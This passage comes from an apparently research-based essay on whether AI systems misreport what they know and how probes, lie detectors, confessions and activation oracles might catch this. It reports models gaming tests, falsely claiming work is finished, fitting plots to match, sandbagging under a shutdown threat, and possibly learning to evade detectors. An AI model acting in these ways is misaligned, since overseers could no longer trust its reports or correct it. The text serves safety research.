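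Training a copy of the model on correct answers, as Burns et al. and Roger et al. did, provides weaker evidence. If the copy does well, the information must be available in the question or the model, but the extra training may have taught the copy how to use it.

Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, looked for false answers that contradict what a model knows. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B, an openly available language model, 400 blog posts and told it to work out each author's gender and commit to one answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. In one case, its reasoning leaned towards a male author, but it concluded that the author was female.

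They then sampled 16 answers for each post and kept those that were both false and persuasive. For these 34 answers, a simple classifier identified the correct gender 74% of the time from the model's internal state just before the model began to reason. This suggests that the model often had information pointing to the right answer.

But with only 34 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 85%. In roughly a quarter of the cases, the classifier was wrong too, so there is no evidence that the model knew better. Some of the answers may have been unlucky draws of the kind Shkolnikov describes, because the researchers sampled repeatedly and kept the false ones. Finding information inside a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it.

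Some false answers may have been ordinary mistakes even in an experiment designed to isolate misreporting. Studies that only count wrong answers will probably include many more such mistakes.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, includes a test in which it is much easier to assume that the model knows the answer. Researchers showed Qwen2.5-7B, a small chatbot, one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed and varied between 0.5 and 1.5 in training.

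If those values were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned as much on average as rejecting it, so a model that always agreed would do as well as one that always told the truth. When the model wasn't told s, its false agreement rate was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after. With the two strategies tied, training left the model's existing habit in place. This is a very small example, but it shows that the outcome of training can depend on how the model behaved beforehand.

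The researchers then told the model how easily each evaluator could be swayed. When they tested it with an evaluator who could not be swayed, the rate fell to 21.6% on average. The model learned to adjust to the evaluator in six of the nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

The test was also easier than the one developers ultimately face. Whenever s was below 1 in training, the honest answer earned more, so the model had already been trained extensively to be honest with a strict evaluator and only had to continue that pattern in the test.

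A second experiment required a larger step. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small chatbot, on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant and no neutral ones. They then tested how evenly it treated opposing sides:

| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% |
| Trained on slanted articles without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with labels that didn't match the slant | 49.4% |
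| Trained with correct labels, then asked to be unbiased | 64.8% |

Ordinary training made the model copy the slant of its examples, and correct labels recovered a little under half of what it had lost. The researchers treat the figures as a rough guide because the AI system that graded the responses came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles. The model already had a concept of unbiased writing before the experiment, but it may have no matching concept for questions that no person understands.

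Neither experiment needed a strategic model. However, the method deliberately teaches a model to adapt its answers to a description of whoever is judging them. That could help developers get honest answers, but it also gives the model practice at modeling its evaluator.

### Systems that overstate their work

The older experiments used models far weaker than today's best, and most tested single answers to short questions. By 2026 people were using AI systems for long tasks, where similar failures appeared in a different form. Africa and Pfau describe current leading models as overselling their work, claiming tasks are finished before they are, and gaming their rewards in ways that users would reasonably call dishonest.

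One user complained that a coding model would break something, see a test fail, and claim, almost always without checking, that the test had been failing all along. A physicist who wrote a paper with a model's help found that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors.

These complaints show that the problem has outlasted the models of 2023 and 2024, though they don't show how common it is. The two cases also differ in what the model knew. The coding model made a claim without checking it, so it may have had no better information to hide. In the physicist's case, the record of the model's work contained the adjustments, which makes it much more plausible that, in the finished plots, the model misreported what it knew.

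Training on tasks that are hard to check could produce both. If graders can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, they will reward both, much as error-free labels reward both the reporter that tells the truth and the one that says what evaluators would say. Work that only looks finished usually takes less effort.

Researchers disagree about how strategic this is. According to Africa and Pfau, models seem abashed when someone catches them and then do the same thing again, whereas a person would often get defensive or invent a cover story. Easy admissions are evidence against a long-running plan to deceive. They are weaker evidence that a model isn't trying to make each piece of work look good, since admitting a mistake may be what pleases the user once it has been exposed. Researchers also disagree about whether some models were reasoning about how graders would score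 them.

Africa and Pfau tested whether training a model on false answers makes it more dishonest in general. They trained Qwen on its own reasoning about the blog authors, with correct conclusions in some versions and false ones in others. They then asked it 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese state censors. Training on false conclusions made the model no more evasive than training on correct ones. Training on the persuasive false answers that seemed to contradict the model's knowledge had a slightly larger effect on these questions, but no effect on a separate test of lying under pressure.

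That differs from Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which learning to cheat on programming tasks led to deception and sabotage. A wrong guess about a blogger may not count as misconduct the way cheating does. But when Africa and Pfau explicitly told the model to play a deceiver, the results still didn't move in a consistent direction. The researchers suggest that general deception may require a stable role, private information the model can keep and use over time, or repeated success at concealment.

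Training can also make models more honest. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied models that made statements they believed to be false in a range of test settings. Further training on general examples that discourage deception was among the most effective remedies, along with prompts that encouraged honesty. Some honesty therefore seems to carry over to new situations, but researchers can measure this only where they can establish what the model believes.

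## Whether misreporting without strategy is easier to detect and correct

A human simulator has no reason to hide the information in the system's predictor, and training has not rewarded the system for disguising it. A schemer that adapts to tests might have a reason to hide it. People who are optimistic about misreporting without strategy therefore expect that researchers can read the truth from the model's internal state even when its answer is false.

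That state consists of activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes a text. Researchers read them with a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate, for example, the probability that a statement is true. Probes usually learn from labelled examples. If people supply the labels, the probe is another reporter and could learn what people believe, as the first reporter did.

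### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without using labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers write out each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both texts. From each "Yes" text they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then adjust the probe to minimise, on average over all pairs,

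[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²,

where p(yes) is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text being true, and p(no) the same for the "No" text. The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
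|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same total, so the method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This choice makes slight use of the correct answers, and it means no score could fall below 50%.

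Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using the probe.

In an experiment closer to misreporting, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS, a probe reading the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. When CCS read a later part of the network, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much like that of the model's own answers. This fits the optimists' view, since the information survived inside the model and faded only near the output. But only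 one model showed this effect, and a prefix with correct answers affected models in a similar way, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the format was unfamiliar, not because the model imitated the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues did not test the method on models that lie. They also note that it works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and that nobody knows when models do this.

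### A short list of candidates

Burns hoped that a refined version would work on models that know more than people do. He assumed that such a model would not try to obscure its own representations. A human simulator fits that assumption, but a sufficiently capable schemer might not.

Even then, he worried that the method would find "what a human would say" instead of what the model believes. It is useful for a model trained on human writing to represent what people think is true, and people's opinions about a statement and its negation are roughly consistent too. He guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only what a human would say and have no separate feature for their own beliefs.

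His answer rested on three hypotheses:

- A model consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that satisfy the same logical constraints as truth.
- Researchers can find all of them, perhaps by repeating the search and requiring each new feature to differ from the earlier ones.
- One of them is what the model itself takes to be true.

If all three hold, researchers only have to choose from a short list of candidates, which he imagined as two to eight. He suggested testing the candidates on questions that no person can answer, which researchers could do without knowing the right answers. On these questions, the feature for what a human would say should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give confident predictions.

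This test is clever, but it only removes candidates whose ignorance shows up as low confidence. A feature for what an astrologer would say might show just as much confidence on questions nobody can answer. The test's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how many such features there are. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) expect there to be many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

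### Finding whatever is most prominent

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also prove that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting truth. The questions can be divided into two groups in any way, such as by whether they have an even or odd number of letters. If the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text for one group, and the reverse for the other, both terms of the loss are zero, so it scores as well as a probe that detects truth perfectly.

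The proof has the same limit as the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. It shows that a useless probe could score perfectly, but not that training would find one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels fell to chance accuracy (50%). The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, as did a substantial share of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

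Nobody would expect a real dataset to contain anything so odd, so they then inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism, but it left out her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer for companies and were accurate on everything else. The simpler methods were mostly accurate in this version.

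The experiments with Alice are the most relevant to a human simulator, because the probes seem to have found a person's belief instead of the truth even though the model had no motive to conceal anything. Farquhar and colleagues caution that when the prompt states Alice's opinion outright, the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

Later assessments have mostly agreed that the consistency term contributes little to CCS's results. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS makes similar predictions to a standard method that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the paired activations vary most. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair to the method that addresses the same difficulty. Subtracting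 the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

The truth can still be present in the activations. In the film experiment, the difference between good and bad reviews was visible there, but less prominent than the difference between "Banana" and "Shed". Researchers would find the difference between reviews if they knew what to look for.

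### What probes recovered from models trained to err

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made probing easier by training the probes on some correct answers. They first trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for instance, a model that sees "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so it marks 23 + 45 = 78 as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false.

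These models are a reasonable stand-in for systems that misreport without strategy. They make systematic errors because training rewarded those errors, and they gain nothing by misleading anyone.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. They scored each probe by how often it rated a true statement above a false one, where guessing gives 50%. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 53% on average, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 87%. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 79%, recovering about 75% of the difference between those two scores. In the tests without the shift from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89% of the difference.

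CCS did worse, recovering 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions, the use its inventors intended. On one model, varying the wording of the prompts cut its recovery from 67% to nothing. However, CCS rarely learned to follow the model's output, whereas labelled probes on the later layers sometimes did. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend reading the earliest layer that carries nearly the full signal.

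These results are the strongest evidence for the optimistic view. The truth was almost as readable in Bob's prompts as in Alice's: probes trained on correct answers in each scored 86.2% for Bob and 86.7% for Alice. The model had learned to say something false without losing the correct information.

But the truth was unusually useful to these models, because the same training rewarded them for giving Alice the right answer to the same kinds of question. The SmartVault's predictor also needs to keep track of the diamond to make its forecasts. A general chatbot that always repeats one popular mistake may have no such use for the truth. More extensive training may also make the truth harder to read. When the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the share that the best method recovered fell from 76% to 69%.

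A more basic limit of the experiment is that whoever labelled the probe's training data did not share Bob's mistakes. The experiment tests whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, but in the vault case researchers would need to know whether the probe follows the truth or the labellers' beliefs. Mallen and colleagues say they didn't test this because nobody can check a probe's answer to a question that even experts can't answer.

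They also tried to flag false answers without recovering the true ones. They recorded the probes' usual outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new case was. Without having seen any of Bob's mistakes, this detector could rate one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. It doesn't depend on signs of intent, which makes it attractive for catching unplanned errors. However, a quirky model answers Bob differently from Alice, whereas a human simulator makes the same calculation in an easy scene and a tampered one, so any anomaly would have to show up in the predictor.

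### Detectors that learn from lies

Most lie detectors have a different purpose from these probes. They learn from examples in which somebody has instructed, pressured or trained a model to say something false, and pick up whatever distinguishes those examples from honest answers. That difference might be a sign of an intention to mislead. A human simulator may show no such sign, because it reaches its false answer about a stolen diamond the same way it reaches its true answer about a safe one. This is the main reason to think that misreporting without strategy could be harder to detect.

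In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple prompts, such as ones telling a model to pretend to be an honest person. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings where Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, answered deceptively. They found the probes promising for monitoring but not good enough for a robust defence.

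A harder test came from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as asserting something one believes to be false, and argue that most models other researchers had trained to lie didn't clearly meet this definition. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. So they trained 13 models that reason in writing about a hidden behaviour before denying it in their answer. One set used the user's gender to shape advice and then denied knowing it.

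They measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest statements. When a prompt told models to lie, the four detectors reached median scores between 81% and 85%. On the models that had been trained to lie, they scored:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained-in lies |
|---|---|
| A judge that reads the model's written reasoning | 82% |
| A probe that reads activations after the question "did you lie?" | 65% |
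| The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 52% |
| A classifier based on the model's replies to unrelated questions | 50% |

The judge had an advantage because the researchers used the written reasoning to confirm what the models believed. For one group of models, they also compared trained lies with prompted versions of the same lies. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted versions but failed on the trained ones, so the training itself seems to have removed the signal it relied on. The other two failed on both versions.

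These models were aware of what they were hiding, so the study doesn't test unaware errors directly. It still gives reason to doubt that lie detectors will catch a human simulator, whose false answers also come from training and whose written reasoning, if it has any, might describe only the video. The truth probes of Mallen and colleagues did much better on trained-in errors, although the two studies used different models and measures. The probes probably did better because they detect what the model represents about the question, which doesn't require the model to represent that it is lying.

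Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, come closest to separating lies from unaware errors. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess-playing model chose a worse move after the prompt warned that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high. In another, a star marked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The model picked that answer and justified it with an argument about the question that didn't mention the star.

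Researchers trained Gemma-3 models to judge whether an answer was a lie. For types of lie in the training data, the detectors rated the lie as more likely to be a lie than the honest answer in 95% of pairs, up from 60% without the extra training. For new types, the figure stayed at 70–75%, barely better than without the extra training. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless against deliberate underperformance. Where detection did carry over, the lies were superficially similar. For example, a detector trained on models that denied being able to do one task could spot underperformance at chess.

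Hopkins and colleagues give several possible explanations, two of which involve errors without strategy. The part of the model that explained the starred answer may have had no access to the reason for choosing it. If so, it concealed nothing, and training it to confess would require it to report a reason it couldn't access. Some agreement with users may also have been a reflex rather than a decision to mislead. The labels support this to some extent. A second check by GPT-5 changed about 25% of them overall and 46% in a setting where models judged statements presented as their own.

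Existing lie detectors also struggled to generalise across the kinds of lie in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests. According to a *Literature Review* of it, the collection contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, with the lies sorted by what they are about and why the model tells them. Errors a model is unaware of have no obvious place in this scheme, because they aren't lies and so have no motive to sort by.

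### Asking a second model

An activation oracle takes a model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained such oracles on a mixture of tasks, including predicting the text around a set of activations. In the paper's example, researchers had trained a model to help users guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. Given the model's activations, the oracle revealed both the word and the purpose of the game.

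Unlike a lie detector, an oracle can be useful even when the model isn't lying, because one could ask it about the diamond. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training made oracles better at unfamiliar tasks, which gives some hope that they would work on questions for which nobody has labelled the answers.

However, an oracle is also a reporter that learned from questions with known answers, and it can pass its tests without reading the model's knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If the text contains enough to answer the question, its answers would match those of an oracle that does read the model's knowledge. Answering from reconstructed text is very close to what a human simulator does. The secret word is a better test than most because the model never says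 it, but the people running the test still knew the word.

### Asking the system itself

When a human simulator is asked whether its last answer was honest, it predicts what a person watching the video would think. The person sees a diamond, and the reporter said there was one, so the reporter answers yes. Both answers have the same flaw, which is that they report what the person would believe. The reporter can therefore give the second answer without trying to protect the first.

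The experiments probably contradict this less than they first appear to. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, scored 98–99% at identifying its own lies with simple prompts, while small models were near chance. But models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves, although the first question requires no introspection. The high scores probably depend heavily on clues in the conversation, such as a threat of shutdown or an instruction to protect a client's image. A transcript from the vault would contain no such clues.

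Asking can also produce false alarms. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and secret training. It had neither, but 17–27% of its answers, depending on the question set, falsely indicated that it did.

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more reliable by rewarding them separately. The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks, but a quarter of the time trained it on a "confession", a report written after the task on whether it had broken OpenAI's policy. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, models often confess to bad behaviour that their main answer hides, and they still do so when they produce the answer without any written reasoning.

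OpenAI found that wrong confessions usually resulted from ambiguous instructions or from the model not realising it had made a mistake, rather than from an attempt to mislead. So at least in these tests, the method caught knowing violations better than unaware ones, which is the reverse of what the optimistic case would suggest. Many of the unaware mistakes may not have been misreports. But a human simulator would fail in the same way even when its predictor had the right answer, and the confessions alone would not show whether a given mistake was a misreport.

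### From detection to correction

Mallen and colleagues point out that a detector that is often wrong can still help if it makes different mistakes from the model. Suppose a model and a probe each answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 68% of questions, and on those the shared answer is wrong only about 6% of the time. People can then concentrate on the 32% where they disagree. But if both have learned what people believe, they make the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

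Developers could also train the model until the detector no longer flags its answers. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, found that this reduces deception under the right conditions, including a detector that catches most lies and training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The model may learn to evade the detector without being strategic. Training that penalises a model whenever a probe finds a contradiction rewards any change that stops the probe from finding one. The model might start telling the truth, or its activations might shift so that the probe no longer reads them correctly. Gradient descent could find the second solution without the model representing the probe, much as a reporter can come to pass a consistency check. The optimistic case assumed that nothing in training rewards disguise, but this training would. Developers can instead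 use the detector only to check the finished model, but they then need another way to correct what it finds, such as labels from people who have learned what actually happened.

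## What follows for handing alignment research to AI systems

In the race argument, strategic deception is the point after which overseers can no longer rely on research by AI systems. If systems can misreport without strategy, that may be the wrong point to watch for. But a human simulator isn't pursuing anything, so it isn't obvious why its mistakes would do more than occasional damage. The amount of damage would depend on what people connect the simulator to.

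### Searching for the plan that looks best

Suppose the SmartVault's search rates plans by the reporter's answers about whether the diamond will be safe. If the reporter is a direct translator, a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake gets a low score. If the reporter is a human simulator, that plan gets the score a person would give after watching the video, so a plan that produces a perfect picture may score higher than one that protects the real diamond.

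In an invented example, the search has 51 plans to choose from. Fifty are sound, and each looks 8 out of 10 to the reporter. One loses the diamond but looks 10 out of 10. Someone who picks a plan at random takes the flawed one about 2% of the time, while a search for the best-looking plan takes it every time. The reporter is equally wrong about the flawed plan in both cases. If the search draws some of the plans at random and takes the best of those, its chance of taking the flawed plan is the number drawn divided by 51:

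| Plans compared | Chance of taking the flawed plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 51 | 100% |

Flawed plans can be much rarer than this. If one plan in a million is flawed in a way the reporter misses and looks better than any sound plan, a search that compares n plans picks a flawed one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for a thousand plans, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million. A reporter could therefore be right about nearly every possible plan and still be wrong about the one the search picks.

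The system's reporter predicts what a person would think, and its search only compares scores. Together they can find a trick that no thief has thought of, even though neither is trying to deceive the owner.

Searching less hard reduces the risk. If the owner accepted any plan that appeared to score at least 8 out of 10 and chose among those at random, the chance of taking the flawed plan would fall back to 2%. But over fifty such choices, the chance of taking a flawed plan at least once would be about 63%. The owner would also give up any benefit a harder search might have brought.

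Researchers run a search of this kind whenever they try many methods and keep the one with the best results. Measuring again usually reveals whether a method won by luck. If it won because the evaluator is systematically wrong about it, measuring again doesn't help, since the evaluator will repeat the mistake.

### A misleading safety assessment without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies similar reasoning to the bootstrapping argument. In its version, many copies of Agent N help people align its successor, Agent N+1, and the work ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1 and repeat the process.

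Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, which is the outcome that proponents of the race argument hope for. Their definition of scheming is broader than Carlsmith's and covers any agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, whether or not it behaves well in training to gain power later. They also set aside the possibility that the researchers find no solution and know it. They worry about convincing research with errors that nobody notices, which would leave developers confident in a successor they had failed to align.

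They expect such errors in what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. Proving a theorem isn't fuzzy, and deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Judging what an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable one is much harder. Alignment researchers can't avoid such judgements, because they can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause serious harm and watching. They have to measure something else, such as its answers on honesty tests, and decide how much that tells them.

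Combining the evidence is another such task, and it can go wrong even if every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. For example, suppose overseers initially think there is a 50% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so its probability is about 0.1%.

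Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence about scheming. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. Fifty more papers based on the same theory couldn't bring it below 5% while the chance that the theory is wrong stayed at 10%.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make them worse, and their abstract gives four reasons:

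- Training on human approval concentrates an agent's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- Agents may make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Solutions for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents that share weights, data and training are likely to share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

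The evidence for these reasons varies. The one about approval applies the learnable-errors argument to research, and it fits experiments in which training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. The one about unfamiliar arguments is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues cite cruder mistakes from models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

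In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists of the 19th century widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led the field to drop the idea. But developers might discover an error in a safety assessment only after they have deployed a dangerous system. This is less of a problem for weak systems, whose failures people can survive and learn from, but those lessons may not apply to a much more capable successor.

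Some of the errors that concern Bowkis and colleagues aren't misreports. An agent that overlooks a connection between ten papers may know no more about it than its reviewers do. The safety assessment is equally wrong whether or not the agent knew of the connection, but a method for eliciting latent knowledge would help only if the agent knew of it.

### Three dates instead of two

The possibility of misreporting without strategy adds a third date to the two in the race argument:

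- **Useful research:** AI systems can do alignment work that people wouldn't otherwise finish in time.
- **Strategic deception:** AI systems can mislead their overseers consistently and competently in pursuit of a goal.
- **Divergence:** AI systems' reports begin to differ from what the systems know, on questions that matter for safety.

Overseers can rely on the research from when it becomes useful until strategic deception or divergence arrives, whichever comes first. Suppose strategic deception arrives four years after the research becomes useful. By the race argument, overseers would then have four years of trustworthy help. But if divergence arrives after one year, they have only one year, and they may not notice when it ends because no system has turned against them. If divergence arrives before the research becomes useful, they have no such period.

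A system's reports won't diverge from what it knows all at once, because it can be honest about some questions and not others. A model that misreports a blogger's gender does little to undermine alignment research, but it is more serious if a model misreports whether new training removed its successor's bad habit or only taught the successor to hide it in tests.

A human simulator looks honest as long as people can check its work, and goes wrong beyond that limit. If AI research is valuable mainly because it goes further than people can, we should expect it to become untrustworthy just as it becomes valuable, even if strategic deception is decades away.

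Divergence could even come first, because an agent doesn't need superhuman insight to know something its reviewers don't. For example, it may have run an experiment twelve times and written up only the best result. Any reviewer could understand this, but the paper doesn't mention it. If reviewers reward good results and can't see the number of runs, training may favour omitting the other eleven.

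John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. AI control is research on preventing harm from AI systems even if they are scheming. Wentworth thinks disaster is most likely to come from "slop", meaning AI output that looks good but is wrong. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a response to his post, calls this plausible. In Wentworth's scenario, a company wrongly believes it has solved alignment and goes on to build a much more powerful system.

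A commenter on the response objected that if an AI system's ideas about safety only sound good, its ideas for improving itself should have the same defect, so it couldn't build the dangerous successor either.

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* argued that training rewards real success where people can check results, but otherwise rewards whatever suits the evaluators' predictable biases. The same system could therefore make real breakthroughs in one field and produce slop in another. The commenter pointed out that AI systems already did their most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest. They also thought that really powerful AI would probably need a new kind of system, which makes it risky to extrapolate from current ones.

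If this is right, AI systems may speed up capabilities work before they can give trustworthy answers about safety. Developers can directly measure whether a change makes a model better at programming, but they must rely partly on judgement to decide whether it makes the model safe in situations nobody can test.

### Research that people can check

Useful research and divergence come apart if much of the useful work is work that people can check. Carlsmith argues for this in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

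| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Measure whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Normal science | Experiments and predictions, sometimes with formal proofs | Testing whether a monitoring method works |
| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Deciding whether an overall safety strategy is sound |

An idea can be deep without being conceptual in this sense. Carlsmith counts relativity as normal science, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because people could test its predictions.

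He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Companies will also want to automate biology and other sciences that raise similar evaluation problems, so they have a commercial reason to solve those problems. He is more worried about conceptual research. People have long disagreed about philosophy and politics, and he doesn't think their judgement in those areas is reliable enough to train or check an AI system with confidence.

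Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the experimental work first. AI systems could then run many experiments on the methods people use to evaluate research, such as debate, tools for reading a model's internal state, and tests of how training carries over to new situations. Better versions of these methods would make it safer to automate the conceptual work. The goal at this stage is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith expects this to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, and he is cautiously optimistic that it won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

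If a system at this level knows about as much as the best experts, a simulator of those experts would also give much the same answers as an honest reporter. That wouldn't hold for what the system knows about its own work, such as experimental runs it didn't report. Carlsmith points out that when people evaluate a colleague's work, they often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to examine its work more closely.

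Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that experimental work is easy to check. When an agent searches for dangerous behaviour in a model, it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret what the model does and what to report. Reviewers can repeat the experiment and get the same result without noticing that the agent never tried the situation in which the model fails.

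Carlsmith accepts that the final safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. The remaining disagreement is whether people can do this well when AI systems gathered and selected the evidence. His proposal could delay divergence on many research questions, but people would still have to make the overall judgement that concerns Bowkis and colleagues most.

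Some useful results are easier to check than others. If an agent finds a prompt that makes a supposedly safe model sabotage a project, anyone with access to the model can try it. If the agent finds none, the model may be safe, or the agent may have missed something. One commenter on Wentworth's post hopes that fairly capable AI systems will produce convincing evidence of danger and persuade people to be more cautious. That use of AI research could still work despite divergence, because people wouldn't have to trust the system to accept the evidence.

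### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on the most measurable part of alignment research. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them fix ten known faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking.

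Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. After another model approved the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which heavily penalises a method that makes little progress on one benchmark. On two benchmarks, shares of 60% and 15% give a combined score of 30%, and shares of 60% and 0% give zero.

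For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In conversations that another AI system designed to provoke the fault, the model did better with the agents' methods than without them in almost every comparison. The methods they selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

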